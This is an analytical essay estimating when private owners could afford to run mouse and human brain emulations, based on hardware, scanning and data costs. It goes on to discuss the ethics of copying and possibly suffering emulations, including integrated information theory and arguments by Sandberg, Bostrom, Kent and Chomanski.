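If the first emulation runs on the largest machine anyone can pay for, private buyers will have to wait for the price of an equivalent machine to fall. The wait is the time it takes for computing power per dollar to double, multiplied by log₂(cost of the first emulation ÷ private budget). A fall from $1 million to $10,000 takes 6.6 doublings, and a fall from $1 billion to $10,000 takes 16.6.

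| Cost of the first emulation | Private budget | Doublings | Wait, doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | 3.3 | 6 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| $1 million | $10,000 | 6.6 | 11 years | 17 years | 27 years |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | 13.3 | 23 years | 33 years | 53 years |
| $1 billion | $10,000 | 16.6 | 28 years | 42 years | 66 years |

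The waits depend only on the two budgets, whatever the animal or level of detail. Bigger institutional budgets lengthen the period in which only institutions can run emulations. An institution that spends $1 billion instead of $1 million gets its emulation ten doublings earlier (17, 25 or 40 years), but private buyers get theirs on the same date either way.

Private buyers can shorten the wait by 7, 10 or 16 years if they run a slower emulation in ordinary memory while the institution runs its own in real time on H100s.

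If five-compartment neurons are detailed enough, large companies and governments can already afford the hardware for a slow human emulation, so hardware is not the last obstacle. The memory costs about $54 million today, and enough H100s to hold the emulation in fast memory cost about $880 million. Hardware would be the last obstacle only if emulations need much more detail. At the roadmap's electrophysiology level, the hardware for a slow human emulation costs about $46 billion. If the amount of hardware a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, an institution with $1 billion could buy it in about 2040 and a person with $10,000 in about 2081.

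### If hardware is already cheap

Computers have been powerful enough to run the worm *C. elegans* for decades, but nobody has yet emulated it convincingly. Schons writes that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm has only about 300. A gaming PC can now run all the neurons of a fruit fly, which hasn't been convincingly emulated either. If researchers published the file for an accurate emulation of either animal, private individuals could run it the same day.

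If computing is the last obstacle, Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of increasingly complex animals to appear before human ones, which would give society time to adapt. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could let small projects with relatively small computers move quickly from simple brains to complex ones, so society would have less warning.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg's 2014 model, which gave 2064 as the median date for a human emulation, is an attempt to estimate how likely each case is. For each of its 100,000 scenarios, the program works as follows:

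1. It picks a level of detail at random, centred on electrophysiology and varying by about one level either way. The roadmap's figures turn this into a required computing speed.
2. It picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so the middle value is about $32 million.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical computing prices, so that progress eventually levels off. Hardware is ready when the budget buys the required speed.
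4. It picks a year within the following three decades when serious work on scanning begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years.
5. It picks a date for the neuroscience in a similar way, but with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody knows how hard it is to turn a scan into a working model.
6. The first emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

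Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical prices, and also with a purely exponential trend that never levels off.

| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | usually | rarely | rarely |

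The exponential trend gives later dates because it follows the slow long-run average instead of the faster progress after 2000. In the other two versions, computing sometimes levels off before it is powerful enough, so human emulation never arrives in 20% of scenarios with the main data and 51% with the older data.

When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation uses the project's whole computing budget. The cost would take 11.6 doublings of computing power per dollar to fall from the middle budget of $32 million to $10,000, or 29 years at 2.5 years per doubling. In the model, it could take longer or never happen, because progress slows.

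When hardware is not the last requirement for emulation to be met, the number of emulations that $1 million could run at first varies enormously in the model. If it could run 100, a person with $10,000 could run one immediately. In the most tightly clustered half of these scenarios, $1 million initially runs fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the top quarter it runs at least several billion, and in the top tenth at least 10¹⁶. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extremes.

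Two of his inputs now seem likely to overstate how often hardware is the last requirement to be met. He centred the required speed on 10²² FLOP/s, but the five-compartment model needs about 10¹⁹, or 3 × 10¹⁷ with event-driven software. He also set no budget for scanning, and based its duration on projects like sequencing the human genome. Scanning a human brain could cost far more than the $1 billion he allowed for computers, so scanning may be the last requirement met more often than 8% of the time.

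### Is data the main bottleneck?

Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Wiring alone does not determine how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, so researchers set that response in an emulation using recordings of living neurons. They have never recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons. According to Schons, a crawling worm swings its head so fast that software loses track of the cells.

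The gap is much larger for a mouse. The widest recordings capture about a million neurons twice a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 times a second would produce data 7,000 times faster. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade, and closing the gap at that pace would take about 55 years. It could take longer, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes cannot pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues call whole-brain imaging of a mouse at this resolution physically infeasible. They propose learning to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, using small animals in which researchers can measure both. Nobody has shown that this works for a whole brain.

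Carboncopies is more positive about imaging brain structure. It calls progress there "extraordinary" and argues that this progress has changed the main challenge, but it agrees that recording activity in living brains remains difficult.

The case for a data bottleneck is strongest for worms and flies, whose brains ordinary computers can already run. It is also strong for mice, since the memory for a slow mouse emulation costs about $70,000. For humans, the strength of the case depends on how detailed the emulation is. With five-compartment neurons, the hardware would cost less than 1% as much as a $100 billion scan. With the roadmap's electrophysiology model, it would cost about as much as the scan.

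### What would a scan cost?

Most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain has been proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER software has since cut the work about 80-fold, which would leave about 1,250 person-years.

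| Estimate | Mouse connectome | Human connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's 2023 report, as cited by Schons | $7–21 billion for proofreading, $200–300 million for imaging | none |
| Budget thresholds used by Zanichelli and colleagues | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Schons, first connectome | low hundreds of millions | about $100 billion |
| Schons, later ones | tens of millions | tens of billions |

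The $1 billion and $100 billion figures are the survey's estimates of the budgets at which each project would become viable, not forecasts of the price. Schons's estimates assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. He multiplied his mouse estimate by about 1,000 to get the human one.

Counting the microscopes needed gives a rough check. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would take four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in five years would require about 38,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $19 billion to $380 billion.

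Expansion microscopy could make this much cheaper. It swells the tissue with a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. One such method is sharp enough to map the wiring, but it is slow. Another microscope, which costs $175,000 to $250,000, records data 56 times as fast, but its images aren't sharp enough. If engineers could combine this sharpness and speed, about 16,000 microscopes, costing $3 billion to $4 billion in total, could image a human brain in a year.

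Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome gave a much lower estimate in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He argued that researchers could scan a human brain within a year for under $100 million, and that uploading a person might be possible within five years. With current electron microscopes, that budget would allow about $500 for each microscope-year, while running a microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. His estimate would require a much cheaper imaging method than any in use.

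### When might emulations arrive?

Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years of his 2026 essay. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, and either could cost ten times as much. He also expects the first emulations to be generic brains built from many individuals' data, without any one person's memories.

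On this schedule, individuals might not have to wait to run mouse emulations. If memory per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, $10,000 would buy enough memory for a slow mouse emulation in about 2033, probably before the first one exists. If the first human emulation arrived in 2048, its memory would cost about $120,000 at that rate. A club with $100,000 could afford it within a year or so, and a person with $10,000 after about nine years. That person would not have to wait if memory per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, but would wait 28 years if it doubled every four. If the science took 20 years longer, the person would have to wait only at the slowest rate, for about eight years.

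### Could advanced AI shorten this?

AI systems could take over much of the intellectual work of building an emulation. They could trace neurons, choose which experiments to run, fit the models and write faster simulation software. If they did all this much better than people, decades of research might shrink to a few years. But several physical steps would remain:

- Preparing a piece of tissue for expansion microscopy takes four or five days, mostly waiting for chemical reactions to finish.
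- Neurons grown in a dish for experiments take months to mature.
- Factories would have to build thousands of microscopes to scan a human brain in a reasonable time.
- Scanning destroys the brain. If the team forgets to label an important molecule, it cannot go back, so it would first want to test the whole process on mice.
- Checking that an emulation learns and behaves normally over months requires running it for months of simulated time.

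Some of these steps must happen in sequence, because a mouse trial is of little use until the neuron models work, and a careful team would not scan a person until the mouse trial had succeeded. Even with unlimited money and very capable AI, the whole process would probably take at least six months and more likely over a year. Schons is more sceptical. He expects AI to speed up some steps greatly but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

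Faster science would lengthen the period when only institutions could run emulations, unless AI also made hardware cheaper. If AI made a human emulation possible in 2030 and the price of memory halved every 2.5 years, the memory would still cost about $18 million in 2030, and a person with $10,000 could not afford it until about 2057. Institutions would have human emulations to themselves for 27 years, compared with nine on Schons's schedule. The wait for a mouse emulation would be about three years.

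### Getting a copy and giving it a body

A private individual with the right hardware would still need a copy of the emulation. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres in the world to image whole mouse brains, so there would be few original sources of mouse brain scans. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that companies were unlikely to fund emulations without some assurance of owning the results, which would give them a reason to keep the files private. Scientists who receive public money often publish their data, as they did with the fly connectome. But someone must still fit a model of how the neurons behave to turn a published connectome into an emulation.

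A mouse emulation is easy to move and store, while a human one is a thousand times larger.

| | Mouse, 2 terabytes | Human, 2 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Download at 1 gigabit a second | about 4.5 hours | about six months |
| Download at 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 19 days |
| Online storage at $20 per terabyte a month | $40 a month | $40,000 a month |

A human emulation would fill about a hundred 20-terabyte hard disks. Brain scan datasets of a petabyte or more are already expensive to store and hard for laboratories to share, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the survey's announcement. Storage is unlikely to stop private owners for long, though, because disks cost much less per terabyte than memory, and anyone who can afford the memory to run a human emulation can afford the disks to store it.

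The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, or it will receive no sensations and its commands will have no effect. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish adequate surroundings, which give the brain enough input to function, from convincing ones, which it could hardly tell from reality. Vision needs the most computation of any sense. Producing realistic images 30 times a second takes 500 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, although drawing only what the eye can resolve would take less. Realistic sound in a room two metres across takes up to 16 trillion FLOP/s.

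A slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power for its simulated body and surroundings. At a seventh of real-time speed, about two gaming cards could simulate a human body and convincing surroundings, if the surroundings take 500 trillion FLOP/s at real-time speed.

Connecting the brain to the body is harder. Someone must work out which neurons control each muscle and how each sense should feed into the brain. Eon Systems' team made many of these choices by hand for its virtual fly. Sandberg and Bostrom expected new emulations to need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies. An emulation with frozen synapses could not learn this. They also thought an emulated person would probably find merely adequate surroundings confining. The brain model would run without better surroundings, so the owner could choose whether to provide them.

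## How many copies could private owners run, and why does the number matter?

Someone who can afford one mouse emulation can add more copies of the same mouse very cheaply, as long as the copies cannot learn. The machine's memory limits how many copies it can hold, and its processing power limits how fast they run.

With event-driven software, a mouse emulation with five-compartment neurons needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run in real time. An RTX 5080 supplies about 5.6 × 10¹³, so its arithmetic is enough for one mouse at about a fifth of real-time speed, or ten at a fiftieth. The rule is simple:

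copies × speed = FLOP/s available ÷ FLOP/s for one copy in real time

The same trade-off applies to a machine that keeps the synapses in ordinary memory, except that bandwidth is the limit. It can run one mouse at 1/7 of real-time speed, or ten mice at 1/70 each. Either way, it produces a total of about 3.4 hours of mouse life a day.

### Sharing the wiring

Most of a mouse emulation's 3.5 terabytes describes its synapses. If their strengths never change, every copy can read the same stored wiring. Each copy needs its own memory only for two things:

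- The voltages and channel gates of 70 million neurons take up about 6 gigabytes.
- The spikes of the last few seconds take up about 0.6 gigabytes per second of brain time. The program uses them to deliver signals still in transit and to work out short-term changes in synaptic strength.

Ten gigabytes per extra copy is therefore a generous allowance. That much memory costs $200 at late-2026 prices, compared with $70,000 for the first copy. It is enough only if the program recalculates short-term changes in synapses as needed. Storing two short-term variables for every synapse would take 1.8 terabytes per copy, and sharing data between copies would then save only about half the memory.

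Mouse emulations with long-term learning can share little of their data, because each copy's synapses change differently. An emulation that learns needs about 32 bytes per synapse, of which only the 4-byte address of the target neuron stays the same in every copy. If synapses can also form and disappear, the addresses differ too. A program could store only the synapses that each copy has changed, but that list would grow as the animal learned.

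| Copies of one mouse | Memory, frozen synapses | Cost | Memory, with learning | Cost | Slowdown of each frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 terabytes | $70,000 | 7 terabytes | $140,000 | 7 times |
| 10 | 3.6 terabytes | $72,000 | 63 terabytes | $1.3 million | 70 times |
| 100 | 4.5 terabytes | $90,000 | 620 terabytes | $12 million | 700 times |
| 1,000 | 13.5 terabytes | $270,000 | 6,200 terabytes | $120 million | 7,000 times |

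A club that spent $100,000 on memory could hold about 150 copies of one emulated mouse if the copies were frozen, meaning they couldn't learn. The same memory couldn't hold even one mouse that learns. Each frozen copy would run about 1,000 times slower than real time, so simulating one minute of its life would take nearly 18 hours.

The same holds for people. The first copy of an emulated human would need $54 million of memory, while an extra frozen copy would need about 12 terabytes, or $250,000 worth.

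### What could the world's chips run?

At the end of 2026, the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 human emulations in real time if they did nothing else. That is a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents divided by 20,000 per human. If a mouse needs a thousandth as much hardware as a human, or 20 H100s, the same chips could run 2 million mice. At 26 H100s per mouse, they could run 1.5 million. With 20 H100s per mouse, 1% of the stock could run 20 humans or 20,000 mice.

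The 40 million figure comes from a forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027, which implies about 44 million at the end of 2026. Newer data support this. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it grew 2.25-fold to threefold in 2026, it would reach 34 to 45 million.

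Counting chips in H100-equivalents makes this estimate less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the unit measures how fast a chip performs 8-bit operations. Brain emulations, however, mostly need memory. By this measure, an H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and Google's TPU v6e is nearly as fast but has only 32. The true number of emulations could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than 2,000.

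Running only frozen copies of one person, which could all share the same wiring, would not raise the total much. Memory capacity would no longer be the limit, but each copy would still need the bandwidth of 6,000 to 18,000 H100s to run in real time. The world's chips could then run between 2,200 and 6,700 copies.

Individuals own very little of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

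### What do private owners have?

Most of the computing power that individuals own is in gaming PCs. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its count of Nvidia chips, so any estimate of the private share depends on an assumed number of cards. If people use 100 million gaming PCs, and the average card has 8 gigabytes of memory and performs 10 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, the cards together would have 800 petabytes of memory and 10²¹ FLOP/s. Forty million H100s would have 3,200 petabytes and 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so private owners would have about a fifth of the combined memory and a quarter of the arithmetic. On paper, the gaming cards could run 500 human emulations or 500,000 mouse emulations, and twice as many cards could run twice as many.

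In practice, the memory is split among cards too small to use this way. A compact mouse emulation of 1 to 2 terabytes would fill 31 to 125 cards of 16 to 32 gigabytes each, and few people own more than one or two.

Volunteers could link their cards over the internet, but the emulation would run much slower than real time. Signals between neurons can take as little as a millisecond, so the cards would have to exchange spikes about once per millisecond of brain time. If a message between two homes takes 30 milliseconds, the emulation runs at least 30 times slower than real time. Limited upload speed would slow it even more. With a mouse spread over 125 cards, each card would have to send the others about 280 megabytes of spikes for every second of brain time, which would take nearly two minutes at 20 megabits per second.

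If each of the 125 volunteers ran their own frozen mouse from a solid-state drive, at 350 times slower than real time, together they would produce about 40 times as much mouse life as they could by pooling their cards.

Counting copies can therefore be misleading. If a million people each ran one emulated mouse from a drive, the mice would together live through only as much time as 2,900 mice running at normal speed.

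Laboratories use far more mice than that. American law does not require them to report how many mice they use, and estimates for mice and rats range from about 10 million to over 100 million a year in the United States alone. If each animal lives for four months on average, together they live between 3 million and 33 million years for each year of laboratory use. The world's stock of AI chips could produce about 2 million years of emulated mouse life in a year, which is less than the low estimate. Private owners using drives would need more than a billion PCs to match that estimate.

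If the stock of AI chips keeps growing two- to threefold a year, it could match the high estimate in 2029 or 2030. That would still require using every chip for mouse emulations, and somebody would first have to make one.

### Does a second copy matter as much as the first?

These comparisons treat every copy as a separate animal. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that easy copying could let digital minds vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They also expect rapid turnover, because an owner who deletes a mind can replace it at once with a newer one, which could lead to enormous numbers of short lives. Frozen emulations might be especially short-lived, because their behaviour may stop being plausible within minutes and the owner might keep restarting them.

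Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss how much digital minds could benefit from resources, but their reasoning about numbers applies equally to suffering. They argue that a longer life should be measured by the time a mind experiences, not by clock time. They expected digital minds to think thousands of times faster than people, but privately owned emulations would more likely be slow. A mouse running 350 times slower than real time would experience only about four minutes of pain in a calendar day.

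In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom considers whether an identical copy of a brain adds any experience. Suppose someone copies a brain in severe pain. If identical brains share a single experience, the copy adds no pain, and there is no moral objection to making it. Bostrom finds this implausible. On that view, nobody could cause new pain in an infinite universe, because every possible brain state probably already exists somewhere. He concludes that two identical brains have two experiences.

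He then asks when one computer becomes two. He imagines splitting every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, so that each half runs the same program. The second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs independently. By this test, copies of a mouse that share stored wiring would still count separately, because each has its own neuron states and could respond differently to a different world.

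Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, is more doubtful about the value of copies. He asks whether it is better to emulate one woman, Alice, living the same life N times, or N different people living once each. Copying Alice would cost less, because she needs only one scan. But Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices are as good as a billion different people. He considers the view that each repetition adds less value than a new life would, and the view that repetitions add none. He argues that tiny differences between the copies would not change much, since a life with a briefly altered shade of red is worth almost the same as the original.

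Kent's argument is more convincing for happy lives than for painful ones. Someone who sees little point in giving Alice the same good life twice may still think it wrong to torture her twice. If his argument does apply to suffering, it matters most for frozen copies, because they start with the same memories and never form new ones, so their lives could be very similar. These copies would then count for the least morally, and they are also the cheapest to add. Emulated mice that learn would become less alike, but each would need its own terabytes of data.

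### Treating an emulation like the original

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes how to treat emulations before we know whether software can suffer. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he recommends assuming that an emulation could have the "same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then deserve the same care as a laboratory mouse.

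This principle applies to every copy, including those nobody knows about, so the number of copies matters. Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the computer can erase, alter or illicitly copy an emulation. Gizmodo reports that he also raised the prospect of bootlegged minds. Someone running a mouse emulation at home might not have the colleagues and inspectors who might notice mistreatment in a laboratory.

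In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that the danger to an emulation depends on how much power one party has over it. A being is extremely vulnerable if it needs something that only one other party can provide, and that party is free to withhold it. An emulation on a private computer is this vulnerable because its owner controls its body, its surroundings and whether it runs. Chomanski thinks that several competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central one. But spreading copies among a million private owners would not by itself provide that protection, because each emulation would still depend entirely on one person.

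Deleting a copy is harder to judge. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which someone destroys an emulation and restores it from a backup, so that it loses only its memories since the backup. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that such differences could give emulations a different moral status from people, and that a workable moral code need not settle whether they are conscious. This argument may help us judge deletion, but it helps little with pain, because restoring a backup can erase the memory of suffering but can't undo the suffering itself.

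Even a small chance that emulations matter morally is important if there are many of them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a digital mind called Emma and argues that it would be reasonable to think her at least 50% likely to be conscious and have moral interests, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's below 1%. At 1%, 2,000 such minds would have the same expected moral weight as 20 people. But 20 is only an average. The uncertainty applies to all the copies together, so probably either nearly all 2,000 matter or none do.

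### Could software on an ordinary computer suffer?

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that it could not. According to this theory, consciousness depends on physical causes and effects inside a system, not on the program it runs. The theory's measure is called Φ (phi), and a simplified version works like this:

1. Take a physical system in its current state and work out how strongly that state constrains the system's own past and future.
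2. Divide the system into parts, choosing the division that makes the least difference.
3. Measure how much of the constraint disappears. That is the system's integrated information. If it is zero, the system as a whole has no experience.

Thousands of neurons can act directly on a single neuron in a brain, but each transistor in an ordinary processor acts on only a few others. The emulated synapses are numbers that the processor reads in turn. Supporters of the theory conclude that such a computer consists of many tiny systems with very little integrated information, whatever program it runs. If they are right, an emulated person could describe her pain perfectly and feel nothing. The number of copies would not matter, because even 2 million emulated mice would have no experiences and so could not suffer.

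The theory still allows for conscious machines. A neuromorphic system such as BrainScaleS, which gives each neuron and synapse its own circuit, might have much more integrated information, but private owners are unlikely to have one.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* offers one reply, a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a piece of someone's brain with a device that affects the rest of the brain in exactly the same way. The person's speech and behaviour stay the same, and Zuboff argues that it would be absurd to suppose that their experience had changed. The surgeon could then replace another piece, and eventually the whole brain. On this view, experience depends on what each part of the brain does rather than what it is made of.

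A supporter of integrated information theory can reject the claim that unchanged behaviour guarantees unchanged experience. Zuboff's thought experiment also fits neuromorphic chips better than graphics cards. His devices take the place of the old pieces and act on their neighbours directly, whereas a graphics card simulates millions of neurons in turn on the same circuits. Applying the argument to graphics cards requires showing that this difference is irrelevant.

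Aaronson raised a different objection to the theory by showing that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt the theory, and with it the conclusion that emulations cannot suffer. Even someone who is 90% sure of that conclusion has to allow a 10% chance that every copy can suffer.

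### How much detail does suffering require?

The cheapest emulations are also the least detailed, so the earliest dates at which individuals could afford them matter morally only if a simple model can suffer, and it might not be able to. Chomanski discusses an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might have to reproduce processes inside each neuron, which would make it far more expensive.

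The first two columns of numbers in the table assume that 40 million H100s are used only for emulation. The last column gives the year when $10,000 would buy the hardware for a mouse emulation running at one-seventh of real-time speed, if hardware per dollar doubled every 2.5 years.

| Level of detail | Mice in real time | Humans in real time | A slow mouse for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 4 million | 4,000 | 2031 |
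| Five compartments per neuron | 2 million | 2,000 | 2033 |
| 500 compartments per neuron | 110,000 | 90 | 2035 |
| Roadmap's electrophysiology level | 270 | none | 2056 |
| Roadmap's metabolome level | none | none | 2081 |

If suffering requires detail at the metabolome level, the cheap mouse emulations that private owners could run in the 2030s would be unable to suffer. But simple models could deserve more concern overall than detailed ones, because there could be so many more of them. The same chips could run about 7,000 times as many mice modeled with five-compartment neurons as mice modeled at the electrophysiology level. Even if the simpler mice were only a thousandth as likely to be able to suffer, the expected number able to suffer would be about seven times as high.

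This question already applies to fly models, which run on ordinary PCs, though Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness and ethics out of their survey. At 16 bytes per synapse, a fly's wiring takes 0.8 gigabytes, and each extra frozen copy needs a few megabytes more. A 16-gigabyte gaming card could hold more than a thousand copies, though they would share its processing power.

Under Sandberg's principle, such a model could have whatever experiences a real fly has, though there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Flies themselves may not feel pain, and the model lacks learning, hormones and spontaneous activity. It also has no equivalent of an animal's lasting distress after an injury.

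The second reason would apply equally to a mouse emulation with the same gaps, so someone who thinks the fly model's neurons are too simple for suffering should also doubt that a point-neuron mouse could suffer in 2031. If point neurons are enough, there is less reason to dismiss the fly models that people can run at home today. People who run these models could easily take the precaution of not stimulating the neurons that detect injury unless an experiment required it.
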